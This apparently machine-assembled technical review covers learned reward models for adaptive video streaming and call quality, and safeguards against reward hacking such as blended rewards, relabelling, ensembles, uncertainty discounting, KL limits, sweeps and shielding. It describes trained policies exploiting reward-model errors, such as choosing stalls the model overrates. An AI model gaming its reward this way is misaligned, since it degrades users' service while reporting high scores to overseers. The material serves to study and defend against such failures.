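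Adding a fairness penalty to an existing reward can make the outcome less fair. Mbrice and Liu penalised Aurora for exceeding its estimated fair share and measured fairness with Jain's index, which is 1 for an equal split and 0.5 when one of two connections takes everything. Two unmodified Aurora connections scored 0.90. Pairing a penalised connection with an unmodified one gave 0.88 with the best penalty and 0.64 with the strongest. Against CUBIC, the best penalty widened Aurora's advantage from 9.5 to 13 times. Making Aurora four times as sensitive to packet loss narrowed it to 5.2 times.

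### Equal bandwidth and equal experience

An equal split of bandwidth can give viewers unequal picture quality, because video at 1 megabit per second looks better on a phone than on a large television. *End-to-End Transport for Video QoE Fairness* (Nathan, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2019) describes Minerva, a system that tries to raise the lowest average experience among the videos on a link. Each player calculates a weight from its buffer and its video's quality at different bitrates, and takes bandwidth in proportion to that weight. Together, the videos take only about as much bandwidth as the same number of ordinary connections would.

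Compared with two standard congestion-control algorithms, Minerva improved the quality of 15% to 32% of videos by as much as a step from 720p to 1080p. When videos started and stopped at different times, it cut total stall time by an average of 47%, partly by moving bandwidth from players with full buffers to players whose buffers were about to run out. The quality gains are calculated rather than based on viewer ratings, and Minerva follows designed rules instead of a trained policy.

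Weil, Ringsdorf and colleagues (2024), in *FairStream*, tried the same goal with reinforcement learning. They simulated a phone, two televisions and a 3D video viewer on one link. Each player's reward was 25% its own experience, from a hand-built formula, and 75% fairness, which is highest when all four have the same experience. The table compares three controllers under the same rule for dividing bandwidth:

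| Controller | Own experience (0–1) | Fairness (0–1) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest bitrate | 0.11 | 1.00 | 44.9 |
| Highest bitrate that recent throughput allows | 0.85 | 0.85 | 85.2 |
| Trained with PPO | 0.69 | 0.96 | 88.9 |

The first controller is almost perfectly fair because everyone's video stalls badly. The trained policy seems to have learned a milder version of this behavior. It earned more reward than the simple throughput rule, but its viewers had a worse experience and more stalls. Weil and colleagues suggest that it sometimes allowed stalls because equally poor quality counts as fair. Minerva avoids this by aiming to help the worst-off viewer, since making everyone's experience equally bad would lower the score.

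### Viewers unlike the average

A reward based on average ratings can also miss minority preferences. About a tenth of the Waterloo raters preferred steady low quality to changing quality, so a policy trained on mean scores would give them the changing quality that most others prefer. Some unusual viewers aren't counted in the average at all, because standard rating studies exclude people whose scores look abnormal.

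*Empowerment of Atypical Viewers via Low-Effort Personalized Modeling of Video Streaming Quality* (Peroni, Gorinsky and colleagues, 2023) studied how much a personal model helps atypical viewers, defined as the 10% whose perception is furthest from the median. The 120 participants, mostly recruited through a crowdsourcing site, each scored 120 clips from 1 to 100. Each clip had four two-second chunks, plus any stalls.

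Peroni and colleagues trained each personal model on 50 of the person's scores. The first 10 clips were random. After that, the program chose clips that differed from those already rated, both in their measurements and in their predicted scores. They estimate that rating 50 clips would take about 22 minutes. They then compared the personal models with ten existing models on 30 other clips. They had fitted most of the existing models to the group's mean scores.

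They report an accuracy improvement of at least 42% for all viewers and 85% for the 12 atypical ones. This means the best existing model's typical error was 1.42 times that of the personal models for all viewers and 1.85 times for atypical ones, so the personal models reduced the error by about 30% and 46%. The new method also beat the best existing model by 27% to 30% when both were trained on personal scores, so part of the gain came from the type of model and the choice of clips.

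It's less clear how much this would change a controller's decisions. Six of the atypical viewers gave median scores between 29.5 and 38.5, and the other six between 80 and 90, while the median of the mean scores was 61. Someone who rates every clip 25 points below everyone else may still want the same bitrates, in which case a personal model would predict their scores far better without changing the video. The reported errors combine such differences in level with differences in taste, and only differences in taste call for a different policy.

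The paper describes a hypothetical platform that could train a personal ABR policy. Q+ has since trained such policies with simulated viewers. LingXi personalises a live controller, but only based on how each viewer reacts to stalls, so it can't help a viewer who dislikes changes in quality.

### Who gives feedback

People in a rating study score every clip they are assigned, but users of a real service mostly choose whether to respond. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) describes the usual pattern in online reviews, where people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to leave a rating. *Analysis of Problem Tokens to Rank Factors Impacting Quality in VoIP Applications* (2018) reports direct evidence of something similar in internet calls, where users were more likely to fill in a follow-up questionnaire after calls they had rated 1 or 2 out of 5.

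Suppose 1% of calls are poor, and users rate 10% of poor calls but only 5% of good ones. Out of 10,000 calls, the service receives 10 ratings for poor calls and 495 for good ones, so the poor call rate appears to be 1.98%, about twice the true figure. If a new controller reduces poor calls by a tenth, the reported rate also falls by about a tenth, to 1.78%. A randomised test can therefore measure a relative improvement quite well despite a strong bias in the ratings, provided that users in both test groups respond in the same way.

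A controller could lower the rate of reported faults without making calls any better by changing the kind of fault. For example, it could replace freezes, which annoy people enough to complain, with a constant slight blur. A reward trained on voluntary ratings would have the same weakness, because its training data would contain few examples of faults that people put up with silently.

The survey's design also affects the answers. *On Design of Problem Token Questions in Quality of Experience Surveys* describes a randomised experiment on 900,000 Skype calls, in which the problems users reported depended strongly on each option's position and how the form displayed it. Putting the options in random order greatly reduced the effect. Microsoft (2025) announced that Teams would replace its five-star rating with a thumbs up or down, and warned that reported poor calls might rise because more users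 would respond. Comparing poor call rates from before and after that change could make a good controller look bad.

The Teams reward largely avoids this bias because it is based on panelists' ratings of assigned clips, but the poor call rate used to evaluate it is still affected. Kuaishou avoids surveys by predicting when people leave, but many people leave for reasons unrelated to streaming quality. These studies examine surveys and predictors, so the effect of biased feedback on a trained controller has been argued but not measured.

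### The rest of the session, and the bill

The people who rated video for Teams, the Waterloo dataset, and Peroni and colleagues watched clips lasting 6 to 28 seconds, not counting stalls, so they could not report whether a fault would have spoiled a two-hour film or made them cancel a subscription.

This limit also affects the controllers in Jade and Q+, because their reward models receive only the last seven chunks. If stalls are more than seven chunks apart, no window contains two of them, so the model gives the first stall of the evening the same score as the tenth when the surrounding chunks are the same, even if the viewer is losing patience. LingXi's predictor handles this better because it receives a history of the viewer's recent stalls.

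Training adds a second limit by giving less weight to later rewards. With four-second chunks and a discount factor of 0.99, a reward just under seven minutes away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. A return visit the next day doesn't count at all, because the training session has ended. These limits follow from the design of the systems, but how much they affect viewers is unknown, because participants in the tests of Jade and Q+ weren't asked to watch a full session. Kuaishou's live test measured total watch time, which is closer to what a service cares about, but it lasted only five days.

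Ratings also leave out the cost of data, because people in a rating study don't pay for it. Raising the bitrate from 2.85 to 4.3 megabits per second uses about 650 megabytes more per hour. If raters even slightly prefer the sharper picture, a policy trained on their scores will choose it whenever the connection allows, even for someone near the end of a monthly data allowance. The same applies to battery use. DeLoad's live test showed that saving data needn't reduce watch time.

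An engineer could subtract a penalty from the learned reward for each megabyte, but someone would have to decide how many points of predicted experience a megabyte is worth. Ratings of picture quality can't supply that number, so the reward would again contain a weight set by hand.

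## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Designers can add terms to the reward by hand for things that ratings omit, such as the cost of data. To deal with errors in the learned reward itself, they can limit the reward model's influence on training, correct it with new ratings, discount its less certain scores, keep the policy close to familiar behaviour, or test the result before release. Researchers have tried some of these on network controllers, but much of the evidence comes from language models and simulated puzzles.

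### Starting with the simple reward

Jade's linear model never gives a longer stall a higher score, while its neural model agrees with raters more often. Huang and colleagues use both in one reward:

reward = ω × linear score + (1 − ω) × neural score

The weight ω is the policy's entropy divided by its maximum. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability p over the available bitrates. With six bitrates, its maximum is log 6, or about 1.79. Jade averages the entropy over the situations that arise in each training session.

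The table uses invented probabilities to show how the reward changes during training. The last column assumes that lengthening a stall from 0.6 to 0.8 seconds raises the neural score by 0.15, as in the earlier example of a controller that chose to stall, and lowers the linear score by 0.10.

| Stage | Probabilities of the six bitrates | Entropy | ω | Reward for the longer stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
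| Early | 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.71 | 0.95 | −0.09 |
| Late | 0.90, then 0.02 for each of the others | 0.49 | 0.27 | +0.08 |
| At Jade's target entropy | – | 0.10 | 0.06 | +0.14 |

Early in training, the linear model outweighs the neural model's error, so the policy learns to avoid the longer stall. Once ω falls below 0.6, the longer stall earns a higher reward than the shorter one. The blend therefore protects the policy while it learns the basics, but the protection weakens as ω falls.

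These weights describe each model's influence only if the two scores vary over similar ranges. The paper says that the two outputs differ in meaning, but not whether Jade rescales them. If the linear score varied ten times as much as the other, a weight of 0.06 would still give it a large influence.

Jade also uses entropy to choose its training material. Before each round, it gives every network trace (a recording of throughput) this value and trains on the highest:

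recent average entropy + √(0.2 × log t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times Jade has used that trace. The second term favours traces that Jade has used less often. After 1,000 rounds, a trace with an average entropy of 0.5 and 100 uses has a value of 0.62, while one with an entropy of 0.3 and only 10 uses has 0.67, so Jade picks the less-used trace.

Huang and colleagues choose high-entropy traces because those give the linear model more weight, which limits the harm from the neural model's errors. Jade mostly chose traces averaging 1 to 3 megabits per second, as expected, because on a very fast link the top bitrate is always right and the policy soon becomes certain. Selecting traces this way improved the final policy and shortened training, but it may have helped only by giving the policy more practice on difficult links.

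On validation recordings, Jade, the policy trained on the blended reward, scored about 25% higher than policies trained on either reward alone. The neural model computed those scores, so the comparison with the linear-only policy favours Jade. The comparison with the neural-only policy is fairer, because both policies were trained using the neural model. Jade's results on stalls and picture quality give some independent support, since no other controller in the main comparison beat it on both. Adding the linear model takes little extra work, because it has only four weights to fit.

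### Does a confident policy mean a reliable model?

Low entropy means that the policy puts most of its probability on one bitrate. A policy that has learned to exploit an error in the neural model will also have low entropy, so low entropy doesn't show that the model scores the resulting session correctly.

Huang and colleagues rely on an indirect connection. They expect the linear reward to lead the policy to sensible behaviour, where the neural model is more accurate, which is plausible because the rated sessions came from working ABR algorithms. But entropy would fall whether or not the policy behaved sensibly, since Jade adjusts its training to reach an entropy target of 0.1. ω therefore changes much as it would on a fixed schedule. Huang and colleagues didn't compare it with one, so the benefit of using entropy is unknown.

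Good sessions may also be unsafe, because one of the neural model's known errors occurs at a VMAF of 80, which a competent policy will often reach. A more direct signal would be disagreement between the two models, such as one score rising and the other falling as a stall gets longer. Jade could raise ω for those sessions at any stage of training, although this would also suppress the neural model in some cases where it was right.

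### New ratings for each new policy

Q+ corrects its reward model as the policy changes. Jiang and colleagues start with a policy trained on Jade's linear formula and then repeat these steps:

1. The viewer watches videos delivered by the latest policy and rates some of them.
2. Q+ trains a new reward model from scratch on all of the viewer's ratings so far.
3. It replaces the old rewards in its stored experience with scores from the new model.
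4. It fine-tunes the policy in a simulator on both stored and new experience.

The ratings describe sessions that the current policy produces, so they can expose an error in the reward model that the policy has begun to exploit. If the reward model overrates short stalls and the policy starts causing them, the viewer will see those stalls and can give them low scores.

Relabelling, the third step, is necessary because Q+ learns the value of each bitrate choice from past experience. Suppose a stored choice caused a stall, the old model gave it a reward of 0.030, and the best value available afterwards is 2.00. With a discount factor of 0.99, the choice is worth 0.030 + 1.98 = 2.010. If a choice without a stall is worth 2.000, Q+ ranks the stalling choice higher. When the new model lowers the reward to 0.012, the value falls to 1.992 and the ranking reverses. Relabelling requires no further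 ratings or simulated downloads because the stored record already contains the reward model's inputs.

Q+ then samples experiences in proportion to the square root of the error in their predicted values, so one with four times the error appears twice as often. Discarding the old experience hurt the policy more than dropping this sampling method did.

After three sessions with five ratings each, Q+ outperformed every competing algorithm by 5.69% to 29.39% across network conditions. The simulated viewers always responded and were consistent, so the test doesn't show how well the loop works with people who are tired, change their minds or stop responding.

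Fifteen ratings are a small demand on a viewer, but the computation is substantial. Each round uses a million simulated steps for one viewer, or about 46 days of video in four-second chunks. Pensieve's simulator would take almost two hours to run these steps, not counting the time to train the networks. Jiang and colleagues simulated only eight viewers because of the computation required. A service with millions of viewers would probably have to group people with similar tastes.

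Some viewers also get worse service. Q+ lagged behind its competitors at first, and the loop can correct an exploited error only after someone has watched the bad sessions.

### Why did the policy-gradient version get worse?

Pensieve-F, the fine-tuned version of Pensieve, went through the same loop of new ratings and refitting, but it got worse while Q+ improved. Jiang and colleagues consider Q+'s value-based learning more robust to imperfect rewards.

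A policy-gradient method such as PPO learns from sessions that its current policy has just produced, then discards them. Q+ can reuse a wide range of earlier sessions and rescore them whenever the reward model changes. But value-based learning picks the action with the highest predicted value, so it too can favor actions whose predicted value is mistakenly high, and its greater robustness isn't obvious.

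Pensieve-F may have failed for other reasons. A million steps may be enough for Q+ but too few for PPO. Q+ also restarts its exploration in each round, whereas a policy that has converged on the linear reward may try few new actions. Jiang and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately. They could do so by training Pensieve-F directly on the simulated viewers' true preferences. If it still declined, errors in the learned reward couldn't be the cause.

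### Asking several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can warn that a score is unreliable. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine them: take the mean, take the lowest score, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. In this invented example, three models score three plans, and the multiple is 2:

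| Plan | True score | Models' scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.60 | 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Overrated by two models | 0.20 | 0.95, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Overrated by all three | 0.20 | 0.86, 0.85, 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The mean ranks the safe plan below the plan that two models overrate, but the other two methods correctly rank it higher. All three methods choose the plan that every model overrates.

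Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much such shared errors limit an ensemble. If J models each have an error variance of σ² and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the average error is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Under the same assumptions, the models' expected disagreement is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. The table sets σ to 1:

| Models | Correlation | Equivalent number of independent models | Variance of average error | Expected disagreement |
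|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, going from five models to 100 hardly helps. Disagreement among the five models is also misleading, because it falls from 0.80 to 0.32 as their average becomes less reliable. Engineers who relied on low disagreement would therefore be more confident in the less reliable ensemble.

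The damage grows with the amount of search. Afrin and Shihab prove that if a program picks the best of K candidates, the ensemble overrates that choice by at most √(2v log K) on average. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the ensemble's average error. With MPC's 7,776 sequences, the limit is 4.2 standard deviations of one model's error for a single model, 1.9 for five independent models and 3.5 for five whose errors correlate at 0.6.

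They also prove that no calculation on the models' scores can reveal an error that all the models share, so detecting one requires outside evidence. If every model scored some kind of session 0.3 too high, the scores would be the same as if the models were right and those sessions really were 0.3 better.

For a streaming service, that evidence would be human ratings, which contain errors of their own. If the panel happens to rate a session too low, all the models seem to have overrated it, so rating noise looks like an error the models share. Afrin and Shihab remove this effect by comparing the models with two separate measures of quality and keeping only the error pattern that appears in both. Two separate panels could provide these measures if their errors were unrelated.

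An ensemble trained only on SQoE-IV would probably have highly correlated errors, because every member would learn from the same five clips and 1,350 sessions. Mixing different kinds of model, such as KSQI and a neural network, might help more than training the same network several times. Every model has to run for each reward, but the extra computation matters little in a simulator if the networks are small.

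### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the score of an action when either the value models or the people rating it disagree:

adjusted score = average value / (1 + λ × uncertainty)

In one test, a program moved around a ten-by-ten grid towards a goal. Three squares were traps that paid a reward but that the designer wanted it to avoid. Over the last 100 episodes, ordinary Q-learning with a neural network entered traps about 4,290 times, compared with 274 for the new method, a reduction of 93.6%. (Another table gives 141 and 10 for a grid of the same size with a simpler baseline.)

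The average reward fell from about 166 to 1.2. Much of that drop is intended, because the earlier total came largely from traps. But the goal was worth 10 points, so the program may have reached it only rarely. A streaming policy could similarly avoid every uncertain session by always choosing the lowest bitrate, but few viewers would be satisfied with the picture quality.

When scores are negative, as Pensieve's often are during a stall, the formula can also favour a worse and less certain action. Suppose one action has a score of −1.5 with no uncertainty and another has −2 with λ × uncertainty equal to 1. The adjusted scores are −1.5 and −1, so the second action ranks higher. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score applies only to positive values. Shifting every reward above zero would avoid the problem, but would also change how strongly the formula penalises uncertainty.

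Singha assumes that rewards are more likely to be wrong where uncertainty is high, an assumption that fails when all the models share an error. The grid test also used simulated human raters. Two other methods use different estimates of uncertainty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises outputs whose internal representations are unusual for the starting policy, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates uncertainty with ensembles or by prompting a language model.

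These studies concern language models, grid puzzles and simulated robots, so they show how such penalties work but not how much they would help a network controller. Some network controllers use similar caution for other purposes. RobustMPC divides its throughput forecast by 1 plus its largest recent error, which turns a forecast of 2 megabits per second into 1.6 after an error of 25%. Khairy and colleagues explain that the Teams system trains two critics and uses the one with the lower average prediction to avoid overestimating returns. Both critics learn from the same audio and video scores, so comparing them can't reveal a mistake in those scores.

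### Staying close to known behaviour

A policy is less likely to find strange sessions if training keeps it close to a trusted policy. Language model training usually does this by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is β times the policy's KL divergence from the trusted policy, so a larger β penalizes the same divergence more. If the policy chooses one complete output, the penalized reward is highest on average when each output's probability is its probability under the trusted policy multiplied by exp(reward/β), with the results rescaled to add up to 1.

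Suppose 2% of the trusted policy's sessions are flawed, and the learned reward is 1 for those and 0 for the rest. At the end of training, the share of flawed sessions would be:

| β | Flawed sessions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |

A strong penalty limits the damage, but it would limit an improvement just as much if the 2% were excellent sessions that deserved their higher reward. The penalty depends on how common a session was before training, not on whether people like it. If flawed and excellent sessions were equally common before training and the reward model scored the flawed ones slightly higher, the flawed ones would end up more common at every value of β.

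The penalty can also be small when a rare kind of session becomes much more common. Raising its frequency from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006 to the divergence. If the reward model gives such a session 1,000 points and an ordinary one 1, the average learned reward nearly doubles, although 999 sessions in 1,000 are unaffected. Jade's neural model has no upper limit on its output, so errors of this kind are possible in principle. Q+ limits its scores to a fixed range, which is a simple way to prevent them.

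Limiting how much more common the policy can make any kind of session gives a firmer guarantee. In the earlier example, where 2% of sessions are flawed and the average error is 0.02, a limit of five times keeps flawed sessions to at most 10% and the error in the model's estimate of the policy's average reward to at most 0.1. However, the limit also prevents excellent sessions from becoming more than five times as common.

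*PIRA* (2025) similarly says, in its review of earlier work on language models, that such limits reduce reward hacking but often leave possible gains unused. Some also fail to prevent hacking. In Singha's grid test, a method that limits the size of each policy update entered traps 4,359 times, slightly more than ordinary Q-learning did. Many small updates can still add up to a large change. A method that distrusts unfamiliar actions did no better, entering traps 4,367 times.

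*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that, in language models trained to reason, stronger limits during offline training made reward hacking worse when the models later learned online. The problem arose when the models produced outputs unlike the reward model's training data. An offline limit should therefore not count as protection for any later training.

Staying close to the old estimator may have helped the Teams estimator avoid bad failures, but it left little chance to learn responses that the old one never tried. Khairy and colleagues also describe OnRL, an earlier system that learned during live mobile video calls. OnRL used a restricted set of actions and a reward based on network measurements. A restriction on actions is easier to check than a penalty on divergence, but someone has to know which actions are safe.

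### Sweeping the model for wrong-way scores

Engineers can look for some errors before they train a policy. In a sweep, they change one input while holding the others fixed and check that the score moves in the right direction. Huang and colleagues plotted Jade's neural model this way and found that some scores moved in the wrong direction.

The following scores are invented, but they have errors in the same places. Every chunk has the stated VMAF, and only the length of one stall varies.

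| Stall (s) | VMAF 10 | VMAF 40 | VMAF 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The score should never rise down a column, but it does in four of the five steps at VMAF 10, in none at VMAF 40 and in one at VMAF 80. It should never fall across a row, because the whole video looks better and the stall is the same. It falls once, from 0.12 to 0.08 in the last row.

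The number of errors is a poor guide to their importance. The four rises at VMAF 10 add up to only 0.05, and a player seldom gains by showing such a bad picture. The single rise at VMAF 80 should block the model's release, because it is 0.15 and a player with 4.9 seconds in its buffer can reach it, as the earlier example showed.

The result also depends on the spacing of the sweep. If the scores change linearly between the points in the table, a sweep in half-second steps at VMAF 80 would give about 0.74, 0.55, 0.55, 0.37 and 0.25. These scores never rise, so the model would pass.

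A practical sweep would start from real sessions, because trying every combination of ten values for each of the model's 21 inputs would take an infeasible 10²¹ evaluations. Trying ten stall lengths at each of seven positions in all 1,350 SQoE-IV sessions takes 94,500 evaluations, which is little computation for a small network. Engineers should also include sessions from the new policy, since the errors it exploits are likely to appear in them.

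With a monotonic network, engineers can skip the check on the direction of stall penalties, but not the check on their size. Jade's sweep gave a correct warning, because the controllers that relied only on its neural model later stalled too much. This single case doesn't establish how often a model that passes will produce a good policy.

### Testing the policy on people

The next check is to show people sessions from the new and old policies and ask which they prefer. This supplies the outside evidence that an ensemble lacks, and it needs far fewer ratings than training a reward model does. SQoE-IV, for comparison, has more than 40,000 ratings. If viewers prefer the new policy's session 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons have an 80% chance of detecting the preference. A 55% preference needs about 800 for the same chance. Several comparisons from one person aren't fully independent,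 so a real test should be somewhat larger.

Some of the comparisons should come from sessions where the learned reward predicts the biggest improvement. If the policy is exploiting the reward model, people are most likely to disagree with the model on these sessions. Engineers should report these results separately from those of a random sample, because the sessions don't represent what an average viewer will see.

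A test separate from the reward should measure both stall time and picture quality. A fixed limit on stalls isn't enough. The 5% limit on the stall ratio that Huang and colleagues use would have rejected the planner that relied on Jade's neural model but passed the policy trained on that model, despite its excessive stalls. Comparing each new policy with the one it replaces would be more informative.

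### Releasing it in stages

A live test can find problems that a panel misses, and releasing the policy in stages limits how many people those problems affect. But complaints give slow feedback. The table shows how many ratings each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from the old Teams estimator's 1.8% poor call rate. It also shows how many calls it takes to collect those ratings, assuming that users rate about one call in 300, as the earlier estimate for the Teams test implies.

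| New poor call rate | Ratings per group | Calls per group |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (double) | 1,300 | 400,000 |
| 2.7% (half as high again) | 4,300 | 1.3 million |
| 1.98% (a tenth higher) | 90,000 | 27 million |

A small first stage can therefore rule out a disaster but will miss moderate harm. Even the full Teams test, with about 12.5 million calls in each group, would probably have missed a 10% increase. Automatic measurements, such as freezes, are available for every call, so engineers can get an earlier warning by tracking them separately from the learned score.

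Teams first ran its new estimator in the background. This kind of test can catch crashes, slow responses and estimates that differ greatly from the old estimator's. But because the new estimates don't affect what participants see and hear, the test can't show whether the estimator exploits its reward.

A rule-based fallback limits the damage from bad policy decisions after release. For example, a streaming player could block any chunk whose predicted download time exceeds the video left in the buffer. With 4.9 seconds left, it would block a chunk that takes 5.7 seconds and allow one that takes 3.7, regardless of how the learned reward scored them. The rule would sometimes block a risk that viewers would have accepted, and it would miss stalls caused by a bad throughput forecast.

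Singha describes a general version of this called shielding, in which a monitor prevents unsafe actions, and points out that a policy can obey every such constraint and still exploit its reward. Khairy and colleagues don't mention an automatic fallback in Teams. In Kuaishou's LingXi, HYB's own protection against stalls is close to an automatic fallback.
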